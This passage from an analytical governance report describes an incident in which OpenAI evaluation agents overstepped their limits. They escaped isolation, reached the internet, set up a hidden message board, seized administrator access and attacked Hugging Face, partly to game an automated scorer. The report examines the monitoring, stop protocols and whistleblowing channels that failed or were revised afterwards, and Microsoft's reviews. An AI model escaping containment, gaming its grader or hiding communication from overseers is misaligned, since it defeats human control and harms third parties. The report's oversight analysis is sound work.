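| 19–20 July | Security staff, then the executives | To stop the evaluation and later shut down the research model | An earlier link to Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July |

In May, the team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. Both contradicted the assumption that the agents were isolated. OpenAI has not explained why these observations did not reach its security leaders. The team may have taken them for ordinary cheating, which is common in training. OpenAI had incident procedures, at least on paper. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework, which addresses its legal duties and includes a section on detecting, triaging and reporting critical safety incidents.

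On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to a shared internal service. The alert of 27 June reached the people responsible for responding, who correctly traced the suspicious activity to ExploitGym and the message board but advised that the run could continue. Their reasoning is not public, but a plausible explanation is that they expected hacking because the test asked agents to hack. OpenAI did not revoke the agents' credentials until 5 July, eight days after the alert.

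By then the agents' heavy use had knocked out the service, and the responders reacted much more firmly. They found that someone had taken control of the service, and they shut it down the same day. On 6 July they told the supplier about the flaw. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders in charge of this response did not know about the message board, although staff had come across it in May and again in June. The repair wiped the board only as a side effect. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents got back on the internet and set up a new board. If the leaders had known about the earlier sightings, they might have asked whether it was safe to restart the models at all, as well as whether the service was fixed.

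OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI contacted the company "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer" to ask about its own data (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). An alert on 19 July about an attack on OpenAI's own systems led to the discovery. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that agents read 956 stored secrets in those systems, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. On 20 July, nine days after the Hugging Face intrusion began, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, compared findings with Hugging Face, and concluded that OpenAI's agents were probably the attackers.

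Before the attack, employees noticed something three times in six weeks, but nobody with authority over the tests put the three observations together, so detection was not the main weakness. A drill in which a model escaped from a test might have shown that no one was collecting such reports, but OpenAI had "deprioritized" safety drills in its 2025 framework in favour of continuously testing safeguards.

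OpenAI concedes, "with the benefit of hindsight", that some of the early signs could have led it to respond sooner. The appeal to hindsight is only partly fair. Nobody in June could have known that the agents would attack another company, but OpenAI could already have seen that their isolation had failed. In May, a team had seen that the agents had internet access and contact with each other, and they were supposed to have neither.

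### What outsiders could check

Nearly everything known about these warnings comes from OpenAI. It invited an outside investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the May sighting and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's internal investigation and planned remedies were also out of scope. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims.

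METR therefore provides good evidence about what the agents did but almost none about how managers responded. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents mainly as looking for solutions online, but METR concluded that they could already produce the answers. It found that they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automated scorer worked, in case it rejected an answer they had obtained by cheating.

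Even this part has limits, because the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts, far too much to read themselves. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, add that the investigators relied on Sol, one of the models involved, and had no access to the research model behind 95% of the agents. Greenblatt said that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" on the last visit, when OpenAI supplied a much fuller set of data. The original plan was a single two-day visit, which would presumably have produced a rather different report.

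OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also disclosed that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Jackson and Ford object that the company under investigation chose the investigators and what they saw. This objection applies most strongly to the warnings, which OpenAI did not let the investigators look into.

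State officials may learn more, since Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Sabin, and others have asked it to preserve documents. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that the safety commitments OpenAI made to attorneys general when it restructured cover decisions such as how to supervise an untested model and when to resume testing. On that view, the non-profit, whose board has the Safety and Security Committee, is accountable for what the on-call staff decided in June.

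### New rules for stopping a test

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs soon after the 19 July alert, and by 25 July had ended all training and use of the research model. It then promised to centralise its response to incidents. A new protocol for misaligned behaviour is to define which signs staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who can decide to pause work, warn outsiders or approve a restart. The protocol would fill several of the gaps in the escalation route that existed in May and June.

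The most important change is that, when staff are unsure, the people who want to continue now have to make the case for doing so. In June, and with GPT-4o, work went ahead unless someone made a strong enough case for stopping. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, reasoning and actions. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

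OpenAI says this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company had improved its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. A page would also have helped only if someone acted on it. The responders in June had an alert and correctly identified the cause, so the result under the new rule would depend on what they counted as a false alarm. If they counted strange behaviour in a hacking test as a false alarm, the run would continue. Clear definitions of what staff must escalate therefore matter as much as the 30-minute limit.

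*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in the autumn the company also introduced a new process for raising safety issues internally. In November OpenAI presented Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. Research jobs now stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order, and stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The automatic stop directly addresses the failure in May. A faster manual stop would have made little difference in June, because the responders did not think a stop was necessary.

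The published plans contain much less about how staff can bypass people who resist their warnings. This gap matters more since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

### The training pause and Astra

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It delayed its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August. The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, a considerable amount for a company short of computing power.

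The matter became more urgent on 7 August, when OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had Critical cyber abilities. On 1 September its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the first at that level. Given the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the protections. It then judged the remaining risk acceptable and released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber abilities.

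OpenAI reached the Critical level before finishing the framework update it had expected to complete first. The framework required the company to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused many Astra jobs but let others continue under stricter controls. It is hard to judge whether this complied with the requirement, because the framework contains no standard for the Critical level against which to compare those controls.

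The evidence that Astra behaves better is encouraging but narrow. OpenAI built a simulated version of the hardest ExploitGym tasks in which models could attack surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. A test modelled on one known incident cannot show how a model would behave in a very different situation. OpenAI also says that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, which is consistent with its technical report. However, the report adds that another model from the same family regained administrator access to the shared service on 19 July, in separate activity against OpenAI's own systems.

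The pause and the delay are the clearest changed decisions at any developer discussed so far, and they held up products that OpenAI wanted to sell. Their cause is less clear. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company insists its measures were not simply a reaction to the incident. The Astra rating suggests that the formal process can work when a product is heading for release, since a test result led to stronger safeguards and a later launch. But OpenAI has not said whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the pause or whether the Safety and Security Committee was involved. It is also not yet known whether the changes have reduced harm.

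### A security failure or a gap in the risk process?

On one reading, the incident was an ordinary security failure. Agents reached shared services that should have been better protected, security staff underestimated an alert, and engineers fixed one flaw but missed another. Companies without AI models make the same mistakes. The framework already required strict access limits, layered defences and round-the-clock monitoring for models at the High level. If OpenAI failed to apply its existing rules well enough, more rules about risk assessment would add little.

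The other reading is that OpenAI had built its risk process around releases, leaving its own tests poorly covered. The strongest evidence is that in July the company had protections for its commercial products that it did not use in its research tests. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in those products could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Its automatic reviewer, which checks risky actions before a commercial agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the tests.

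There was a reason to switch off filters that block hacking requests, since they make it impossible to measure how well a model can hack. But that reason does not apply to a monitor that only watches and raises an alarm. OpenAI later ran its simulated test of Astra with safeguards that observed but did not intervene. Security tools did raise alerts in June and July, so The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* goes too far in saying that the escaped model was never monitored. But the models' reasoning was not monitored. OpenAI had concentrated that kind of monitoring on internal coding agents and on training runs it considered riskier.

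The framework addresses some internal dangers. It mentions models that could get past sandboxing and monitoring, and names OpenAI's own infrastructure as a possible target. The advisory group could have chosen to review the research model, and OpenAI has not said whether the group did. But a planned deployment was what usually led to a review, and OpenAI had not planned to deploy this model. The damage to Hugging Face was also far less than what the framework defines as severe harm.

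Both readings are partly right. Weak security explains how the agents could get out, but not why three observations in six weeks never led anyone to question the tests themselves. The gap in the risk process explains that better. Nobody had to write down why it was safe to run thousands of agents with their protections off, so no document stated that safety depended on keeping them apart and offline. With such a document, the odd behaviour the team saw in a training run in May would have been a defeater for the safety argument.

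OpenAI's later statements support this. In August it said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration and has not finished the rules that would require them. Those rules would also have to cover evaluations, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being evaluated at the time.

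## The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers and the channels for raising concerns

OpenAI's new rules for stopping a test work only if employees report what they see. On 1 October 2026, news broke that the company had dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Wang had co-led OpenAI's safety case programme. OpenAI accuses the three of mishandling sensitive information. They say that they followed the rules in force at the time, and that their abrupt dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

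### OpenAI's account

CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that, according to OpenAI, an investigation confirmed violations of its policies and uncovered a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI has not published the details. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company cited several violations but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

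OpenAI said more about the dismissals on 9 October, the day after the researchers published a letter. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes its claim to have found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed. The company denied dismissing them for their safety warnings: "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." It also praised their willingness to speak up. In the statement quoted in Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the closest OpenAI came to explaining the dismissals was to say that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

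### The researchers' account

The three researchers addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. The reason OpenAI gave him, verbally and not in writing, was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni add that the investigation was unprecedented, that internal policies "were being developed in real time", and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood at the time.

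Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow what a model is doing, for example by reading its written reasoning. According to the letter, he coordinated with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The letter does not mention any reason OpenAI gave for dismissing him. Balesni believes the company fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

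Wang's case has no obvious connection with outside evaluators. She says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own. She accidentally opened a sensitive one, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

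The researchers also deny leaking information for a September article in *The Information* that raised concerns about how well people could monitor Astra. They say the article damaged their own work. They also mention rumours about a board-level memo, which nobody at OpenAI had raised with them.

The letter ends with three recommendations. OpenAI should keep the promise Sam Altman made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. As long as safety depends on monitoring, it should not go ahead with developments that make frontier models harder to monitor. It should also support open discussion between its researchers and outsiders, with clear written rules on how staff may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and agreed that monitorability needed commitments from the whole industry,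 including OpenAI. The reported parts of its statement contain no rules on how staff may work with external safety organisations.

### What is agreed, disputed and unknown

OpenAI and the three researchers agree that the company dismissed them, that it cited the handling of sensitive information, and that they had raised safety concerns while they worked there, but they disagree about almost everything else.

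| Question | OpenAI | The researchers | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Korbak break rules in dealing with METR? | Says all three broke clear policies; has not publicly tied this to METR | He followed the rules of the time | The rules, with dates, and his messages to METR |
| Did Balesni share information improperly? | No details | Senior people knew of his work, and he removed sensitive details | The documents he shared, and the executives' recollections |
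| Did Wang misuse access to email? | No public details | She opened one message by accident and reported it | IT requests and access logs |
| Did their views on safety play a part? | No | Balesni believes so | The investigation file, if it records how the decision was made |

OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and Korbak says it objected to how he talked to METR. Both could be true if the company tolerated his opinions but thought he had passed on something he should not have. The letter doesn't claim that OpenAI punished any particular warning. Wang's dismissal would be hard to understand if her account is complete, but OpenAI says the three have left things out. Nobody outside the company can check either claim, so the case is weak evidence that OpenAI retaliates against critics, though it is better evidence about the company's rules, some of which are public.

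### Could staff have known where the line was?

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, counts "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct. Employees may report concerns to an outside authority without telling the company first, and the policy forbids retaliation against anyone who does so in good faith. But the authorities it refers to are regulators, law enforcement and legislators. METR is none of these, so an employee who shares information with METR is protected only if OpenAI has authorised the disclosure.

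That rule works when everybody knows what the company has authorised, but much less well while the company is still deciding. For example, an employee assigned to answer an evaluator's questions may clearly send a file that the lawyers have cleared, but not the model's weights. The employee might then realise that the evaluator is unknowingly working from an incomplete set of logs. Mentioning the fuller set might be part of the job, or it might reveal something the company had not agreed to share. If nobody has written down which it is, the employee may find out only when a manager objects.

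There is no public evidence that Korbak faced this choice, but it is a realistic one, since METR's investigators received a much fuller set of data only on their last visit to OpenAI. When a company makes up its rules during an incident, staff can probably recognise the extreme cases but not the ones in between, and an outside investigation depends heavily on the in-between cases.

OpenAI would answer that its policies were clear. If they were, it could publish the relevant rules without discussing the three individuals, whose privacy is a fair reason for saying little about them. At present the remaining staff have seen the punishment without seeing exactly which rule it enforced. Many will keep well away from anything that looks similar, including conversations OpenAI would want them to have. In the earlier example of an escalation route, a warning led to action about 30% of the time. If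 fear halves the chance that someone passes it on, from 0.6 to 0.3, the result also halves:

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.15

A company can reduce the uncertainty with little effort by naming one person who clears disclosures to evaluators, requiring an answer within a day and keeping a record of each decision. An employee with written clearance then has a much stronger defence than one who went around the process. Embedding evaluators in the company also helps, because they can open the logs themselves and depend less on what one employee dares to mention.

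### What the written channels cover

Arguments about how freely OpenAI's staff can speak began well before these dismissals. When insiders called for whistleblower protection in June 2024, the company pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Two months later, Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman about a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission alleging that OpenAI had used "illegally restrictive non-disclosure agreements".

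Written policies have since become easier to find. In answers collected for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI linked to its public policy, while Anthropic said its own was not public but that it expected to share more soon. Anthropic has now published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. California's SB 53 also legally protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel.

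| | Anthropic's noncompliance policy | OpenAI's policy | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Employees, directors and apparently some outside research partners | Staff, contractors and others who provide services | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they can report | Suspected breaches of the scaling policy | Misconduct and any AI safety concern | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law |
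| Who receives reports | The Responsible Scaling Officer, among others | Usually Compliance | Managers, colleagues with power to investigate, the attorney general or federal authorities |
| Anonymity | Yes, through the supplier NAVEX | Yes, through the Integrity Line | Large developers must offer it |
| What reaches the board | Serious cases and overall trends, under the 2024 version of the scaling policy | Safety concerns that Compliance chooses to escalate | Reports and responses, at least every quarter |

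Anthropic's channel covers the narrowest range of concerns. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) points out that the policy is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handles other misconduct and violations of law under separate rules. The channel also excludes dangers that break no commitment in the scaling policy, so when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it reduced what staff can report as a breach. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists an emergency alerting system and a general forum for safety concerns, but it describes only the channel for breaches as anonymous.

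The officer who receives the reports also helps decide what Anthropic develops and deploys, so an employee who thinks such a decision broke the policy may be complaining to someone who helped make it. The 2024 version of the scaling policy addressed this by sending reports about the officer's own conduct to the board.

OpenAI's policy covers far more, but it treats safety concerns less formally than misconduct. For misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, checks the investigators for conflicts of interest, and normally gives an update within 30 days. For some kinds of case, it may check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation. AIWI welcomed these timelines and the separate category for AI safety, but the timelines appear only in the misconduct procedure.

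A safety concern goes to the Compliance team, which consults experts and may decide that the right people have already considered the matter. It can also pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee. OpenAI states that this process is "not considered a formal investigation". That makes some sense, because an investigator trained to look into fraud cannot settle a disagreement about how dangerous a model is. OpenAI promises to tell the reporter when the review ends, but it sets no deadline, and Compliance has no stated power to halt the unmonitored jobs that the engineer found during the review.

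A report can be hard to classify. The policy lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but an intentional violation of a safety policy as misconduct. Someone who reports a skipped test often won't know whether anybody skipped it on purpose.

SB 53 has stronger feedback requirements. A large developer must give anyone who reports anonymously a monthly update on its investigation and the actions it has taken. It must also share reports with its officers and directors each quarter, withholding each report from anyone accused in it. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

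However, the law protects few people and few kinds of report. Safety researchers such as Korbak and Balesni would plausibly count as covered employees. The engineer in the example might not be covered if they only write software, and contractors are not covered. A "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so many near misses do not qualify unless they also break the law. California's older whistleblower law protects employees more generally when they report suspected violations of law. Neither law gives special protection for telling METR or a journalist. SB 53 would therefore probably not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR, even if they contained a warning about a catastrophe.

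### Do reporting channels reduce harm?

The best evidence on outcomes comes from ordinary companies. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than 1.2 million internal reports from American public companies, using records from NAVEX, which also supplies Anthropic's anonymous channel. They judged how actively a company used its system mainly by the number of reports, adjusting for differences such as size, and compared this with the company's later legal troubles.

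In the results they first announced in 2018, an increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years. A company one standard deviation above average uses its system more than about five out of six others do. If the average company faced 100 lawsuits and paid $10 million in settlements, this heavier user would face about 93 and pay about $8 million, so more reports were a sign of a healthier company.

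The link may not be causal. Well-run companies may both encourage staff to speak and break fewer laws, in which case the reporting system would explain only part of the link. Staff may also report more when they trust their managers, and those managers might have fixed the problems anyway. Stubben and Welch could adjust for differences they could measure, but their study was not a randomised experiment. Most of the reports also concern common matters that an investigator can usually establish, such as harassment, theft or accounting. A report that a model might be hiding its abilities is much harder to resolve, and a catastrophe would be too rare to appear in such data.

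Still, the study suggests a way to test the researchers' claim about fear. OpenAI could publish how many safety concerns its staff raised in each quarter of 2026, adjusted for workforce size. A sharp fall after October would support the claim, especially if the number of incidents had not fallen, while a steady count would weaken it.

### Whether staff know and trust the channels

There is little public evidence on what AI company staff think of their channels for raising concerns. The Future of Life Institute's comparison uses the companies' own answers, and a company can describe its hotline accurately without knowing whether anyone would dare to use it. AIWI has proposed a transparency scale that separates publishing a policy from publishing data on its effects, such as whether whistleblowers were satisfied or suffered retaliation. An anonymous staff survey would be a cheap start. It could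 ask employees whom they would tell about a specific event, such as a monitor that failed for two weeks, and what they think would happen to them.

In November 2026, staff views also reached the public through an Axios investigation that drew on more than two dozen sources. *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* (Farrell, 2026), which summarises the investigation, reports that employees at both companies were in conflict with executives over unreleased models far more powerful than any public ones. In some tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to control. Some employees wanted training to stop completely, while others thought the models could be brought under control. One researcher feared that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", which would defeat many of the current safeguards.

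Anonymous sources cannot show how many employees share this view, and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than average. The October dismissals did not silence everyone, but these people spoke anonymously, so their willingness to talk is ambiguous evidence about fear. Before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on pacing frontier development.

If Farrell's summary is right, the executives already knew about the objections, so a better hotline would not have helped much. The employees lacked the authority to stop the training, and none of the three written channels would have given them that authority.

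## Microsoft: risk review at a cloud provider

Microsoft trains some AI models itself. Through its cloud business, Azure, it also rents out servers and storage and hosts models from other developers, including OpenAI. Customers decide how to use these services, and Microsoft often can't see what they are doing. Its privacy commitments stop it from reading most of their data, though it can cut off their service.

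### What a cloud provider can see

| What the customer uses | What Microsoft can see | What it usually has to learn from others |
|---|---|---|
| A Microsoft application, such as Copilot | Requests, answers and actions, within privacy limits | What people do with the answers |
| A hosted model | Signs of abuse in requests and answers | The purpose of requests that look harmless |
| Rented servers and storage | How much the customer uses, where, and what it pays | What the data are and how the customer got them |
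| Software on the customer's own machines | Almost nothing | Almost everything |

Automated filters on hosted models can catch requests for malware or attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. According to Microsoft's documentation for the OpenAI models on Azure, staff may also read some flagged requests, but approved customers can opt out of this human review. Customers with very sensitive work are the most likely to ask to opt out, so Microsoft may have the least oversight of work where misuse would be most serious. Filters also cannot identify a customer's purpose when the request itself is ordinary, such as transcribing a phone call.

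Microsoft tells its cloud customers that they "must take proactive steps to mitigate misuse". This is reasonable for a hospital whose staff might misuse the service, because the hospital knows far more about them than Microsoft does, but it doesn't help when the customer itself is causing the harm.

Outsiders sometimes know more than Microsoft even about its own products. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes how external researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the standard audit log. Because a second logging system had recorded the activity, Microsoft could search more than 90 million security logs once it knew to look, and it found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

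### The Office of Responsible AI

Microsoft's second line for AI is the Office of Responsible AI. A council above it meets every quarter under Brad Smith, the president, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. Scott is also the executive vice president for AI, so the council is not independent of the people who build the products. The company's responsible AI leaders regularly brief a committee of the board.

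The office's best-known procedure is the review of sensitive uses. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* entry explains that staff must notify the office of such a use, and that further governance steps then follow. A project qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of three things:

- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that decides who gets health care first would
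- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict human rights, as cameras that analyse crowds in public places might

Microsoft counted more than 450 of these cases between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 1,900 since 2019. The first six years averaged about 240 cases a year, so the caseload has nearly doubled. More than 30% of the latest cases involved agents or similar systems, and nearly 30% involved systems that Microsoft built for a particular customer. Microsoft also handled nearly 2,500 cases over the same year in a broader review of generative AI products and features. Employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and software then selects the requirements the product has to meet.

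Microsoft reports a large number of cases and breaks them down by technology and industry, but it does not say how many projects the office stopped or changed. It describes the office as giving guidance to product teams, which is not the same as having the authority to stop a project.

Microsoft's case studies give some idea of which decisions change in practice. Before releasing an image generator, a team found that the model sometimes added children to pictures when nobody had asked for them. The team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. Microsoft released Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, first to selected American adults. However, Microsoft chose these examples, and it isn't clear that the central reviewers, rather than the product teams, were responsible for the changes.

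Both reviews start when an employee recognises that a project needs one. This works fairly well for a product that Microsoft designs, or a custom system whose purpose the customer has explained. But when a customer buys more storage, employees may have no project to submit.

### The framework for frontier models

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its title with OpenAI's document, covers only a small part of what runs on Azure. It applies to Microsoft's own most capable models, and to another developer's model only if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. It therefore doesn't cover a standard OpenAI model on Azure, but Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) states that the company reviewed every flagship model it added to its Azure OpenAI Service.

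Microsoft first tests its own models for general abilities, such as reasoning and software engineering, at four points between early training and deployment. A model that does well gets a closer assessment, which rates its dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft may deploy it only if safeguards bring every rating down to medium or below. Staff must also write a recommendation, which is a safety case in outline, arguing that they have achieved this, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure release.

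The executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the decision. They also judge whether the recommendation was an honest attempt to find out what the model can do, so the people who accept the risk are also the main check on the argument for accepting it. The board and internal audit provide a further check, for which SaferAI's researchers gave an earlier version of the framework half the available marks.

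Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce, which is firmer than any commitment left in Anthropic's policy. But the strength of this promise depends on the ratings that trigger a pause. In February 2026 Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the abilities it tracks. It has not yet set thresholds for either, so nobody can say in advance what test result would lead to a pause on those grounds.

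### The India test

Microsoft and OpenAI also jointly ran a Deployment Safety Board to check OpenAI's models. In a 2023 policy statement, Microsoft said the board's procedures dated from 2021 and that agreed capability thresholds triggered a review before a model's first release or later deployment.

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of the then-unreleased GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the joint board's approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays an April 2026 investigation by *The New Yorker*, according to which Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice.

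Fortune (2023) found that a user had complained about Bing's chatbot in November 2022, months before its public launch, though it isn't clear which model that user was talking to. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI also warned Microsoft about putting GPT-4 into Bing too quickly. Microsoft launched the chatbot in February 2023, and within days it had told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him. Asked about the early complaints, Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 "based on earlier models". That may well have been true of 2020, but Microsoft didn't mention the GPT-4 test.

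The test became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to *The New York Times*. Microsoft first denied the test had happened. According to a letter two members of Congress sent to Sam Altman that August, the company reversed itself after Kokotajlo's report and press scrutiny (Warren and Trahan, 2024). Kokotajlo also said that the joint board learned of the test from reports of Bing's strange behaviour and then did nothing to stop the wider launch.

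People inside OpenAI raised the problem first, but the internal route failed at several points. If *The New Yorker* is right, OpenAI's objection reached Microsoft and had no effect. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, never told its directors about the test. Outside pressure came about two years later and only made Microsoft admit what had happened.

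The main weakness was probably that the joint board did not control the servers. It could withhold approval, but Microsoft had the model and the users and could start a test without that approval. OpenAI also seems to have treated such approvals loosely. According to the same summary, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved one. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reports sworn testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board. A technical lock that kept a model off public servers until the board had recorded its approval would have made all of this harder.

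The Indian test caused no publicly known serious harm, but a completed review might have found the behaviour that embarrassed Microsoft a few months later.

### Withdrawing services from an Israeli military unit

The second test concerned a customer rather than a model. In August 2025 *The Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was storing a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The reporters drew partly on leaked Microsoft documents.

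In May, Microsoft had announced that a review of its work for the Israeli military had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, though it acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. After the August report, it commissioned a second review from the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, Brad Smith told employees that this review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that Microsoft had cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

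Smith credited *The Guardian* with information that Microsoft could not have obtained without breaking its privacy commitments. That is a fair point about the recordings, but the reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business records and did not open the customer's files. Those records showed, among other things, how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. Microsoft therefore already held some of the evidence on which it acted, but did not recognise what it might mean until the newspaper published its report.

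The press raised this problem, and staff also put pressure on the company. Employees had protested against its Israeli contracts for more than a year, and in August some of them occupied Smith's office. Microsoft dismissed several of the protesters, citing policy breaches. The influence of the press is hard to separate from that of staff, since some of the leaks presumably came from staff. There is no public sign that a sensitive uses review or a report through the company's formal channels led to the decision.

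The review led Microsoft to change a decision despite real commercial and political consequences, which is more than most reviews can be shown to have done. It is doubtful that the change reduced harm, since a customer that is cut off may just move to a competitor. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data off Microsoft's servers soon after the August story and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

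In November 2025 Microsoft added a channel called Trusted Technology Review to its existing reporting portal. Employees can use it to raise concerns, openly or anonymously, about how the company develops or deploys technology. Smith also promised closer checks before the company signs contracts that raise human rights questions. Those checks could matter more than the channel because they happen before the customer depends on the service and don't rely on an employee to speak up.

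Staff had reason to want better reporting channels than the old ones. In March 2024 Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board about harmful images that the company's image generator could produce. According to Fortune (2024), Microsoft replied that it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels". Jones told CNBC that he had already reported the problem internally and that Microsoft had referred him to OpenAI, which made the underlying model. A warning about a hosted model can easily get lost this way between the host and the developer. Within days of the publicity, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had complained about, and it has since updated its whistleblowing policy to cover AI concerns.

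### A draft code and the insider comparison

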